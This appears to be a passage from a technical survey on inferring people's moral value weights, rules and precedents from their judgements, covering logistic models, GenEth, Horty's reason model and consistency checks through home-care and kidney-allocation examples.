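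Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of between 4 and 128 people, fitting it to each person's first eight judgements and predicting the other five. They compared it with three simpler models: one set of weights on the characters for everyone, one set of weights on the abstract features for everyone, and separate weights for each person, estimated independently. They report that abstract features, individual weights and the group structure each improved the predictions. The model with independent weights could not benefit from larger samples because it did not use one person's answers to estimate another's weights.

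The model's predictions also tracked response times, which it was not built to predict. Among 1,727 people in the United States, answers took longer when the predicted probability was close to one half. So a weighted sum seems to capture something about how hard a dilemma feels, as well as which way people decide it.

When a model borrows from the group, the group's answers can outweigh the individual's. Suppose three quarters of the care worker's colleagues have the autonomy-leaning weights and one quarter have the safety-leaning ones. The worker's own four answers slightly favour the safety-leaning weights, but with the colleagues' proportions as the prior, the probability that the worker has those weights is only 28%. Someone who differs from the group needs to answer more questions before the model reflects the difference.

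### Learning what each value means

The methods above take the scores as given, but research on value-system learning tries to learn them as well. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), people compare options on one value at a time, such as which of two train journeys is more comfortable, and also say which option they prefer overall. The single-value comparisons show what each value means in that setting, which the paper calls its grounding, and the overall preferences show how much weight each value gets.

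It might seem natural to settle the meanings first and fit the weights afterwards. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a small counterexample, which translates easily to home care. Three care plans have these scores on safety and autonomy:

| Plan | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Plan 3, first scoring | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plan 3, second scoring | 0.3 | 0.7 |

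Both scorings put Plan 3 between the other two on each value, so comparing the plans on one value at a time cannot distinguish the scorings. If someone prefers Plan 1 to Plan 2 and Plan 2 to Plan 3, weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for autonomy reproduce this order under the first scoring, giving the plans totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. No weights reproduce it under the second scoring, because preferring Plan 1 to Plan 2 requires safety to have the larger weight and preferring Plan 2 to Plan 3 requires autonomy to have it.

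The method therefore learns meanings and weights together, prioritizing agreement with the single-value comparisons. This is uncomfortable because it adjusts scores to fit verdicts. The single-value comparisons limit this adjustment, but only where such comparisons are available.

The paper's main experiment used the choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. They derived the single-value comparisons from the route data instead of asking the travellers, and counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes but the other had a shorter interval, so the model could rank either as more comfortable.

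When the model had to use one set of weights for everyone, it put practically all the weight on comfort and matched 80.7% of choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this result more likely comes from the model's freedom in those 28% of cases than from Swiss travellers caring about neither time nor money. The model's comfort score could draw on all four features of a route, including the price, so a large weight on that score doesn't necessarily show that travellers value comfort itself.

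Keeping the values interpretable also meant matching fewer choices. A model that did not have to respect the three values matched 96.4% of choices, but its outputs agreed with the single-value comparisons about half the time at best.

### Choices that unfold over many steps

Sometimes the evidence is a whole course of action, such as a route through a city, rather than a choice between two options. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) score every step on every value and add up the scores. To learn the scores, they ask how much better one course of action is than another on a given value, which removes the ambiguity about Plan 3. They then find the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. This method adjusts the weights until the best behaviour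 under them matches the observed behaviour in how often each situation occurs and how often each action is taken there.

The method was tested on simulated agents with known weights. In a firefighting simulation with two values, professional caution and saving lives at any risk, it recovered the weights almost perfectly. For example, it estimated true weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

In a second simulation, of drivers in part of Shanghai's road network, the learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, but some of the weights were wrong. One driver gave 0 to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to speed. The method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel in this network, so different divisions of weight between speed and sustainability lead to the same routes. The camera cases had the same problem, because autonomy and privacy always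 varied together. The error would matter if the driver bought an electric car and the fastest route no longer used the least energy.

Real people would be harder to learn from than these agents, because the agents followed a weighted sum by design and the learner had access to their full decision rules instead of a sample of their behaviour.

A further risk is that learned values can predict people's preferences well but fail when a system uses them to choose its own actions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights. A model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons correctly predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences in new comparisons. But firefighting policies trained to maximise the learned values scored 0 on a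 measure of how well they served the two true values, compared with 40.5 for policies trained on the true values.

Occasional errors in a value model do little harm as long as it only judges options that people propose, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring behaviour is likely to find those errors. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reduced the problem by asking the simulated firefighters to compare behaviours that the learned policies produced. Agreement rose to 96.8%, and the policies scored 38.8. In a driving simulation with three values, the same change raised agreement from 77.1% to 90.8%.

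### People who simplify before they weigh

In a weighted sum, a patient with four dependants gets twice as much credit for them as a patient with two, but many people don't think that way. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model with two stages. First, the person edits each feature, perhaps by ignoring it, reducing it to "some or none", or giving each further increase less weight. Then the person combines the edited features, for instance by adding them up and applying the logistic function. One feature can also change how the person edits another.

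Cousins and colleagues show that this form follows from a few assumptions about choice:

- The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
- The effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

Together with a technical condition on the range of options, these assumptions imply that a person's choice between two options depends on the difference between the options' totals. Each total is calculated by transforming the option's features separately and adding the results. An S-shaped function turns the difference into a probability. The standard model is the special case in which each feature is multiplied by a constant weight and the S-shaped function is logistic. The logistic function follows from a further assumption by the psychologist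 Duncan Luce, that adding new options never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two existing ones.

The researchers tested the model on people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The data came from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, which also looked at whether people repeat their answers. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed simple rules that people had described in interviews.

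| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, then adding | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum with logistic function | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model does clearly better than the ordinary weighted sum for the simulated rule-followers, but only about as well for real people. Either most participants did little editing, or their editing rarely changed which patient they chose.

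The case for the two-stage model therefore depends on what it can show about a person. For one participant, it indicated that having a first dependant mattered much more than having a second, and that the years of life gained from the transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependants. The weighted sum showed neither pattern, but it predicted this participant's choices nearly as well (76%, compared with 78%). That gap is weak evidence that the participant thinks this way, because the accuracy of both models varied by about five points between random splits of the data. Asking the participant whether the learned rules match how they think would be a better test, and Cousins and colleagues say that such studies with users are still needed.

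### What people say they do

Interviews offer more direct evidence, though people may not know how they decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public. They asked each person to choose one patient from each of three pairs and explain the choices. The explanations for hard cases fell into three groups.

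- **A single prominent feature.** Eight people said that one feature had decided a hard case. They did not agree on which. In the same pair, one person went by the years of life gained and another by the time on the waiting list, and they chose different patients.
- **Points.** Four people counted up the advantages of each patient, and at least one of them gave some advantages more weight than others. When the points came out equal in another case, that person fell back on the most important feature.
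- **No clear strategy.** Two people's explanations were unclear or changed from case to case. Another tried to assign points but got stuck when the patients seemed equal.

Half of the participants applied thresholds to a feature or treated it non-linearly in some other way, sometimes for a moral reason. One participant counted only whether a patient had children, not how many, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. If the participant stands by that reason, a model that gives extra weight to the second child is wrong about their values, even if it predicts their choices well.

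Later in the interview, participants rated five descriptions of how someone might decide. Many said the one that best described them was giving each feature a priority weight and adding up the weights. When asked for the weights, they could say which features mattered more, but not by how much. Weights fitted to people's judgements may therefore be ones they use but cannot state, or they may not correspond to anything in how people decide.

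It is impossible to tell from the predictions which strategy people use, because a weighted sum can give the same answers as some other strategies. On the home-care scale from -2 to +2, weights of 9, 1 and 1 always favour the safer option if the options differ by at least one unit on safety, since the other two values together can contribute at most 8. In such cases, someone who looks only at safety would give the same answers as someone who adds up all three values. Keswani and colleagues doubt that weights are enough to capture the other strategies.

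The interviews have limitations too. The second and third pairs came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers, so these pairs were unusually hard, and people may rely on shortcuts less in easier cases. Some participants also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

### One model for each person, each group or everyone

Keswani and colleagues conclude that models of moral judgement should be individual. Their participants disagreed about which features should count at all. Some thought it right to favour patients with dependants, and others thought this unfair to people without children. Averaging the first group's substantial weight with the second group's weight of zero produces a mild preference for parents that neither group holds.

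Pooling everyone's answers can also make disagreement look like indecision. Suppose half of the care workers have weights of 0.6 on safety, 0.2 on autonomy and 0.2 on privacy, and the other half have the weights on safety and autonomy swapped. If they were asked whether to trade one unit of safety for one unit of autonomy, with k = 5, each care worker would give their preferred answer 88% of the time. A single model fitted to all of them would predict 50% for each answer, the same as if every care worker were indifferent.

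With three options, averaging can even select one that nobody would choose. Suppose a client with dementia wanders at night, and the service can lock the door, leave it open or fit an alarm.

| Option | Scores (safety, autonomy, privacy) | Safety-minded half | Autonomy-minded half | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | (2, -1, 0) | **1.0** | -0.2 | 0.4 |
| Leave it open | (-1, 2, 0) | -0.2 | **1.0** | 0.4 |
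| Fit an alarm | (1, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The average always wrongly predicts what a care worker would choose here. The alarm may well be the best choice for the service, because both halves rank it a close second. But that reasoning assumes a particular way of settling disagreements, and the service can only argue for it openly if it knows that the workers disagree.

An early proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018), kept these two steps apart. It described a way to combine many individuals' preferences into one decision. Kim and colleagues saw this as a natural complement to their own model, and wrote that the combined decision maximises utility across the whole population. With separate models, researchers can also compare this rule with others, such as a majority vote.

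Models that give each group its own weights are a compromise between the two extremes. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allowed three sets of weights for the Swiss travellers instead of one, the match rose from 80.7% to 84.5%. About 262 people still fell into a group that cared almost only about comfort, but about 88 mainly wanted to save time and 38 mainly wanted to save money. The single set of weights had therefore misdescribed roughly a third of the travellers.

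The better match is not strong evidence for the groups, because the method assigns each traveller to whichever group fits their choices best, and adding groups nearly always improves the fit. The purposes of the journeys are better evidence, because the method did not use them. Business trips made up 23% of journeys in the time-saving group, compared with 9% overall, and shopping trips made up 16% in the money-saving group, compared with 8% overall. This also suggests that the groups may partly reflect why people were travelling that day rather than lasting differences in their values, since the same person may well pay for speed on a business trip and look for the cheapest ticket on a Saturday.

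The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement. Two groups scored best on the researchers' index, which gives better scores to groups that differ clearly from one another. The researchers chose three because using two matched only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than using one.

If a home-care service has only four judgements from each care worker, a separate model for each person would be mostly guesswork, and a single model for everyone could hide a split like the one over the locked door. A hierarchical model is a sensible default, provided that the service checks how much of each person's result comes from the group, which it can do by refitting the model with a different prior. If changing the prior reverses the conclusion, as it did for the care worker with autonomy-leaning colleagues, the service should ask more questions before attributing either set of weights to that person.

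## Deriving rules and priorities from decided cases

A set of judgements can be summarised with weights or with rules, such as "call a nurse after any bad fall, unless a relative is already there". The interviews about kidney patients suggested that many people decide by rules at least some of the time. A rule is also easier to explain to the person it affects than a weight of 0.37.

### MedEthEx and its four cases

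In 2006, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented MedEthEx, a program for dilemmas in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scored both options on three duties from biomedical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. The scores allowed 18 combinations. From the right answers to four of them, the program derived a principle that also determines the answer in the other 14. Hooker and Kim report in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) that, under this principle, the worker should challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or give up a large benefit.

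Four cases were enough partly because the developers had fixed the three duties and their possible scores in advance. Anderson and Anderson's later program, *GenEth* (2014), starts with no list of values and instead builds one in conversation with an ethicist.

### How GenEth learns a principle

The ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, scores both options on them and says which option is right. GenEth stores the differences between the two options' scores as a vector and creates a reversed case by changing the sign of every entry. For example, if calling the nurse is right, leaving the client alone is wrong, so a correct principle must accept the first vector and reject the second.

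A principle in GenEth is a list of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for every entry in the difference vector. One option is preferable to another if the differences between them reach all the minimums in at least one clause. The program finds the clauses as follows:

1. Start with a single clause whose minimums are as low as the scale allows. This clause accepts every case, including the reversed ones.
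2. Raise the minimums until the clause accepts no reversed case.
3. If this has shut out a genuine case, add a new clause with the lowest possible minimums. Raise these until the clause accepts no reversed case but still accepts at least one of the genuine cases left over.
4. Repeat until every genuine case satisfies some clause.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this technique, called inductive logic programming, with a car that can take control from its driver. Three features matter in the first two cases: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

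In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another lane that is clear. The car should not take control. Taking control scores (1, -1, -1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, -1, 1), so the difference vector is (0, 0, 2) and the reversed case is (0, 0, -2). The program starts with the clause (-2, -2, -2), which accepts both. Raising the minimum for autonomy, the third value, to -1 excludes the reversed case, so the principle becomes (-2, -2, -1).

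In case 2, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control. The difference vector is (0, 2, -2), and the reversed case is (0, -2, 2). The program starts again from (-2, -2, -2) and must now exclude two reversed cases. A minimum of -1 for autonomy excludes the first, and a minimum of -1 for staying in lane excludes the second. But the resulting clause, (-2, -1, -1), also rejects case 2 itself, which loses two units of autonomy. The program therefore adds a second clause that raises the minimum for staying in lane to 1, which excludes both reversed cases and still admits case 2.

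The principle is then ((-2, -1, -1), (-2, 1, -2)). This means that an option is preferable if it is at most one unit worse on each of staying in lane and autonomy, or at least one unit better on staying in lane.

### When two cases contradict each other

Sometimes an ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, and no principle can fit both. The program GenEth flags the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change one of the answers, add a feature or use a finer scale. In an early demonstration, GenEth had to learn when a system that reminds patients to take their medication should notify a supervisor that a patient has refused. Adding a feature and using a finer scale, which both let the ethicist keep the original answers, each came up in the demonstration.

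The ethicist had said that the system should not notify anyone when a patient refused medication that would only make them a little more comfortable. For the next patient, the medication would relieve debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist wanted the supervisor notified. Both benefits had the same score on a scale from -1 to 1, so the two judgments contradicted each other. The ethicist resolved this by extending the scale for benefit to run from -2 to 2. A later patient with only a small benefit at stake did not respond to the reminder at all. The ethicist wanted the supervisor notified, although the scores matched those of the first patient. To distinguish the two cases, the ethicist added a feature for whether the patient was interacting with the system.

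Both changes seem sensible, because a silent patient may be unconscious. But an ethicist can always find some difference between two cases, so this procedure can also turn a mistake into a new value. Before accepting a new feature, it would be safer to define it in writing and have someone else score the earlier cases on it.

### A principle that prefers both options

Four more cases added two more features: keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The final principle has five clauses.

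| Clause | An option is preferable if it is | Cases that satisfy the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 better on staying in lane | Case 2: take control from a drifting driver |
| 2 | at least 1 better on preventing a collision | Case 4: take control when the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another car close behind |
| 3 | at least 1 better on preventing harm | Case 3: do not stop a driver speeding to hospital; case 6: take control when the driver is about to hit someone; also case 4 |
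| 4 | at least 1 better on the speed limit and at most 1 worse on preventing harm | Case 5: take control from a driver far above the limit |
| 5 | at most 1 worse on each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm | Case 1: do not interfere with a safe change of lane |

The program records which cases satisfy each clause, so it can trace a verdict back to them. If the car takes control from someone who drifts between lanes, the explanation is clause 1, which case 2 satisfies. (The paper's text assigns case 1 to clause 4 and case 5 to clause 5, but the printed conditions fit only the reverse.) Anderson and Anderson regard this traceability as a major advantage over statistical methods. It does make errors much easier to find, whether or not a list of earlier cases can justify a verdict.

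Suppose that in a new case the driver has swerved out of the lane to avoid a cyclist, and the car could steer back. Steering back is better by 2 on staying in lane, worse by 2 on preventing harm, and equal on everything else. Its difference vector, (0, 2, 0, 0, -2), satisfies clause 1, so steering back is preferable. But the vector for leaving the driver alone, (0, -2, 0, 0, 2), satisfies clause 3, so leaving the driver alone is also preferable. Considering the driver's autonomy doesn't resolve the conflict, because neither clause sets an effective minimum for it.

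This happens because GenEth raises a minimum only as far as the reversed cases require. That makes the principle as general as possible, which is useful with so few cases. But none of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm, so the program did not have to limit how much harm clause 1 allows. As a result, the principle is consistent on every case used to derive it but contradicts itself in a situation that a real car could easily encounter.

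Anderson and Anderson describe their starting principle, which accepts every pair of options in both directions, as treating all actions as equally preferable. One might therefore read the result as a tie. However, these ties do not fit together. Take three options that differ only on two features:

| Option | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | -2 |
| Y | -1 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 |

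X ties with Y, since each is better on one feature, and Y ties with Z for the same reason. But Z is better than X on both features, so the principle ranks Z above X. Anderson and Anderson want a principle that can sort every list of actions from best to worst, but this one cannot sort X, Y and Z. They expected further cases to refine it, and a single case about swerving would repair this fault. Anyone using such a program should check every pair of clauses for similar conflicts before relying on the result. A computer can do this very quickly.

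### Could weights have done the same?

Anderson and Anderson use rules partly because, they say, they had formally proved in the work on MedEthEx that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. The six driving cases do not support this, since weights of 1 for preventing a collision, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 2 for preventing harm reproduce all six. In case 2, for example, the weighted sum is 2 × 2 - 2 × 1 = 2. Any fixed set of weights also avoids the contradiction over the cyclist. The weights above produce a tie there, and raising the weight on harm to 3 decides it in the cyclist's favour without changing the result in any of the six cases.

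The MedEthEx principle is an example that better supports their view. Suppose that slight harm scores 1 and severe harm 2, and that respecting a patient's decision scores 1 if the decision is partly autonomous and 2 if it is fully autonomous. The worker must challenge a partly autonomous decision to prevent slight harm. Both scores are 1, so the weight on harm must be larger than the weight on autonomy. But the worker must accept a fully autonomous decision even if severe harm follows. Both scores are then 2, so the weight on autonomy must be larger than the weight on harm, and no weights satisfy both conditions.

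However, this proof rules out weights only if the scores are fixed, and there is usually no strong reason to think that full autonomy is worth exactly twice as much as partial autonomy. If respecting a fully autonomous decision scores 4 instead of 2, and a small benefit scores 1 and a large one 2, then weights of 11 on harm, 6 on benefit and 10 on autonomy reproduce the entire principle. Slight harm outweighs partial autonomy by 11 to 10. A large benefit also outweighs it, by 12 to 10, but a small one, at 6, does not. Even severe harm and a large benefit together, at 34, do not outweigh full autonomy, at 40.

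Rescaling the scores cannot help when the importance of one value depends on another, as when years of life gained matter only if the patient has no dependants. A rule can easily express this by putting both conditions in one clause. Some patterns therefore call for rules, but an analyst should first check whether weights with better-spaced scores would fit the cases.

### Testing GenEth against ethicists

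Anderson and Anderson evaluated the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas from four areas: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then compared the ethicists' answers with GenEth's. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11.

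This result is weaker than it looks. GenEth had learned from 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and it reproduces those by design. Agreement on them shows that the other ethicists shared the first one's views, but it doesn't show how well the principles handle new cases. Only 11 dilemmas were new, and the overall figure is compatible with anything from 69% to 100% agreement on those. The project's own ethicist was also one of the five, and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 85% of the time, ranging from 75% to 89%.

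Anderson and Anderson think better wording would raise the figures. Disagreement was greatest about patients who refuse treatment, an area the Andersons consider too sensitive for autonomous systems anyway.

### Whose intuitions, and what counts as autonomy

Hooker and Kim object to the source of GenEth's verdicts. GenEth follows Ross in treating the convictions of thoughtful people as data, but experiments suggest that irrelevant details of a situation affect moral intuitions. They doubt that professional ethicists do better, although they acknowledge that the research they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour rather than testing their intuitions directly. They also point out that one purpose of machines such as self-driving cars is to avoid human error.

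A second objection is that GenEth can do nothing where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson answer that machines should not make decisions in such cases, and that the program at least shows whether the disagreement is about the features, their degrees or their relative weight. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have no way to avoid a decision, since doing nothing is also a choice. This seems right for a fast-moving car but is less convincing for a medication reminder, which can be set to call a person whenever the case is disputed, though someone still has to decide on that default.

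Hooker and Kim's third objection concerns autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If the benefit to 10,000 shareholders scores 10,000, then violating the manager's autonomy would have to score -10,001 for the system to refuse. With a single shareholder, -2 would be enough. They see no reason why the weight given to the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain.

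This is a serious problem for a weighted sum, but a GenEth clause can set a minimum for autonomy that no benefit overrides. The problem returns if the ethicist has also said, as in the medication example, that a large benefit justifies the same loss of autonomy. Clauses contain only minimums, so any clause that accepts this loss for a large benefit also accepts it for an even larger one. The program would then need a new feature, such as whether the person who loses autonomy is also the one who benefits. That is probably the morally relevant difference, and it supports Hooker and Kim's view that a single score for autonomy leaves out too much.

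Hooker and Kim propose testing the reasons for an action instead of collecting verdicts. It must be rational to believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way, and the action must not interfere with what others have coherently decided to do. By this standard, notifying a supervisor does not in itself violate a patient's autonomy, because the patient's wish that nobody be told is a preference, not a plan of action. Many patients would disagree, as did the biomedical ethicists whose book the Andersons relied on. Hooker and Kim accept that people must still identify the reasons and decide what is rational to believe, so their method also needs human judgement, but at a different stage.

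### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

GenEth replaces the cases with a general principle. In common-law courts, by contrast, earlier decisions bind later ones even when nobody has agreed on a rule that covers them all. The philosopher John Horty built on a proposal by Grant Lamond to develop a precise account of this, called the reason model.

In this model, a decided case consists of the reasons present on each side, the outcome, and the reason or reasons the decision maker relied on. The case ranks the reasons relied on above any combination of the reasons present on the losing side. This ranking still holds when other reasons favoring the winning side are added to those relied on. A collection of cases is consistent if no two cases rank the same two groups of reasons in opposite orders. A new decision is allowed only if adding it keeps the collection consistent.

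Suppose a home-care service has decided two cases.

| Case | For calling a nurse | Against | Decision | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad fall; lives alone | Client objects | Call, because of the fall | Fall above objection |
| B | Missed a meal | Client objects | Do not call, because of the objection | Objection above missed meal |

A third client, who does not live alone, has had a bad fall, has missed a meal and objects to a call. The service has to call, because the objection is the only reason not to, and ranking it above the fall would contradict case A. The service may cite the fall, or the fall and the missed meal together, but not the missed meal alone, because that would contradict case B. It makes no difference that this client lives with someone, since the decision in case A relied only on the fall. If nobody had recorded a reason in case A, the service would know only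 that a fall and living alone together outrank an objection, and it could decide the third case either way.

A fourth client has had a bad fall and objects, but a daughter who is a nurse is already in the room. The service can still call, or it can decide not to, provided it relies on the daughter's presence as its reason. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case, and usually describe it as narrowing a rule, so that "call after a bad fall" becomes "call after a bad fall unless a nurse is present". On the standard legal view, a later court may change an earlier rule only by adding restrictions, and the narrower rule must still give the same outcome in every earlier case to which the rule was applied. Horty shows that this practice and the reason model allow exactly the same decisions.

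The model does not determine which outcome to choose when both are allowed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares precedents to the training data of AI systems, describes how judges choose when past cases support several rules equally well. They appeal to considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle, and the reasons they give guide later decisions, so the order of the cases matters. If the first care worker to meet the fourth client's situation relies on the daughter's presence, that priority binds everyone afterwards, even if it was a mistake, until someone with the authority to do so overrules it.

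### Priorities without amounts

The reason model needs no scores or exchange rates, and the service commits itself only to the comparisons it has made. However, the model can use information about degree only if it is part of a reason. For example, the care worker's judgements J1 (the nurse) and J2 (the walk) contradict each other if the reasons are "safety" and "autonomy". They become consistent if the reasons are "a bad fall", "a mild objection", "a strong wish to go for a walk" and "a small risk", but then neither judgement covers a moderate fall. Horty has extended the model to features that are present to different degrees, although this makes the ranking of reasons more complicated.

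The reason model also has no way to add priorities together. J1 ranks a bad fall above a mild objection, and J3 ranks a worrying symptom above the client's wish to keep it private. Suppose one client has both the fall and the symptom, mildly objects to a call and wants the symptom kept private. The combined difference vector is (3, -1, -1), and every set of weights that reproduces J1 and J3 favours calling the nurse and passing on the symptom. The reason model allows either decision, because no earlier case compared the fall and symptom together with the objection and the wish for privacy together. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, similarly criticise Horty's earlier work on reasons for having no natural way to combine their weights. Leaving the case open may be the right answer if losing autonomy and privacy together is worse than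 the sum of the two losses. Otherwise, the service will have to decide many cases that weights would have settled.

Fixed priority levels decide more cases but discard even more information. *Formal Raising* (2026) assigns a level to each ethical property, such as truthfulness or the protection of life, and an action either violates a property or doesn't. To compare two actions, the system counts each action's violations at every level. It prefers the action with fewer violations at the highest level where the counts differ, regardless of the counts at lower levels. No property has exceptions for particular actions, so the system judges lying to save a life to be right only because protecting life has a higher level than truthfulness. A system that records only whether a violation occurred cannot reproduce both J1 and J2, whichever levels it assigns to safety and autonomy.

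Other recent designs for AI systems make reasons and their priorities explicit. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds a learned theory of reasons to an agent trained by trial and error, so that its behaviour follows the obligations it infers. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) uses a priority relation between reasons and argues that such reasons generalise well because, for example, harm counts against an action in both therapy and transport. It is plausible that a reason counts for or against an action in the same way in both settings, but its strength relative to other reasons may still differ, and the priorities depend on that relative strength.

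Alcaraz and colleagues try to keep both reasons and amounts. In their model, each reason has a weight, and other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel it. For example, a promise stops counting once the other person releases you from it. Experts have to supply the structure, and a genetic algorithm learns the weights from decided cases. It starts with ten candidate sets of weights. In each of up to 100 rounds, it checks how many cases each set reproduces, combines the better sets and changes some weights at random.

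On artificial data with 50 considerations, weights learned from 200 cases gave the right answer in roughly 90% of 300 new ones. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when each training case's correct answer had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one. GenEth could not have learned from such data, because it needs someone to remove the contradictions first. But when Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, accuracy was still between 62% and 73%, depending on how the model combined the weights. Much of the success therefore came from knowing which facts count for or against an action and which cancel others, and in these experiments the model was given that knowledge in full and without errors.

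## Checking whether people's judgements are consistent

The logistic model can be fitted to contradictory answers, which makes it practical but can also hide the contradictions. Suppose the care worker judges a fifth dilemma, J5, in which a client wants to switch off the motion sensors that alert the service to falls. The care worker thinks the assistant should let them. This lowers safety from +2 to -1 and raises autonomy and privacy by one unit each, so the difference vector is (-3, 1, 1). With k = 5 as before, adding J5 moves the best-fitting weights for safety, autonomy and privacy from 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28 to about 0.24, 0.44 and 0.32. Autonomy now has by far the largest weight, and the model gives J1, J3 and J5 probabilities between 39% and 57%, as though the care worker had chosen almost at random in those dilemmas. The analyst cannot tell from this output that no weights can reproduce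 all five judgements.

It is therefore worth checking whether a single value model can reproduce all of a person's judgements, whether the judgements respond sensibly when the amounts at stake change, and whether the person repeats them when asked again. Each check needs its own data, because one person might give the same contradictory answers every week, while another's answers vary around a coherent ranking.

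### Judgements that no weights can reproduce

J1 requires 2S > A and J3 requires S > P. Adding these gives 3S > A + P, which contradicts J5's requirement that A + P > 3S. Comparing the judgements only in pairs would miss this contradiction, because any two of them can be satisfied together. With weights listed in the order safety, autonomy, privacy, (3, 2, 2) satisfies J1 and J3, (1, 1, 3) satisfies J1 and J5, and (2, 6, 1) satisfies J3 and J5.

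The three difference vectors add up to (0, 0, 0). J1 and J3 together gain three units of safety and lose one unit each of autonomy and privacy, and J5 reverses this. The care worker judged each change an improvement, even though together they change nothing. If a weighted sum scored each change as an improvement, the total would be above zero, so no set of weights fits all three judgements.

For larger sets of judgements, a computer can find such contradictions using linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to limits on weighted sums. The check has four steps.

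1. Treat the weights as unknowns that add up to 1, none of them negative.
2. Add one more unknown, the margin, and require the weighted sum of every difference vector to be at least as large as the margin.
3. Find the weights that make the margin as large as possible.
4. If the largest margin is above zero, those weights reproduce every judgement. If it is zero or less, no weights do.

For J1 to J4, the largest margin is 1/7, at the earlier weights of 3, 2 and 2 (scaled to add up to 1). Adding J5 reduces it to zero, at weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which leave J1, J3 and J5 all tied. The solver also returns a multiplier for each judgement, which shows how much that judgement limits the margin. The multipliers are one third each for J1, J3 and J5 and zero for J2 and J4, which shows that the contradiction is between J1, J3 and J5. The nonzero multipliers need not be equal. If J5 had been (-4,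 1, 2), the multiplier for J3 would have been twice that for J1 or J5.

Passing this check is weak evidence when there are few judgements. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the first four dilemmas would have a 9 in 16 chance of giving consistent answers. With the fifth dilemma, the chance falls to 13 in 32. Before interpreting a pass, an analyst should work out how often random answers to the same dilemmas would pass.

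### Repairing a contradiction

The obvious repair is to drop as few judgements as possible. This is harder to compute because it requires an on-off variable for each judgement. The program must switch off as few judgements as possible while finding weights that satisfy all the others. Such integer programs can become very slow to solve as the number of judgements grows. In the example, dropping any one of J1, J3 and J5 makes the remaining judgements consistent, but it matters a great deal which one is dropped.

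| Judgement dropped | Weights that fit the other four (safety, autonomy, privacy) |
|---|---|
| J1 (nurse) | 4, 10, 3 |
| J3 (symptom) | 1, 1, 3 |
| J5 (sensors) | 3, 2, 2 |

The care worker appears to value autonomy, privacy or safety most, depending on which judgement is dropped. The arithmetic gives no reason to drop one rather than another, and all five judgements may be sound.

One of the scores may be wrong. If switching off the sensors reduces safety by two units instead of three, weights of 6, 8 and 5 reproduce all five judgements. The model may also be missing a value. If the client finds the sensors humiliating, and switching them off adds a unit of dignity, then weights of 3, 2 and 2 on the original values and 6 on dignity reproduce all five judgements. Before adding dignity to the model, the service should check whether it also helps explain the care worker's answers to other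 dilemmas.

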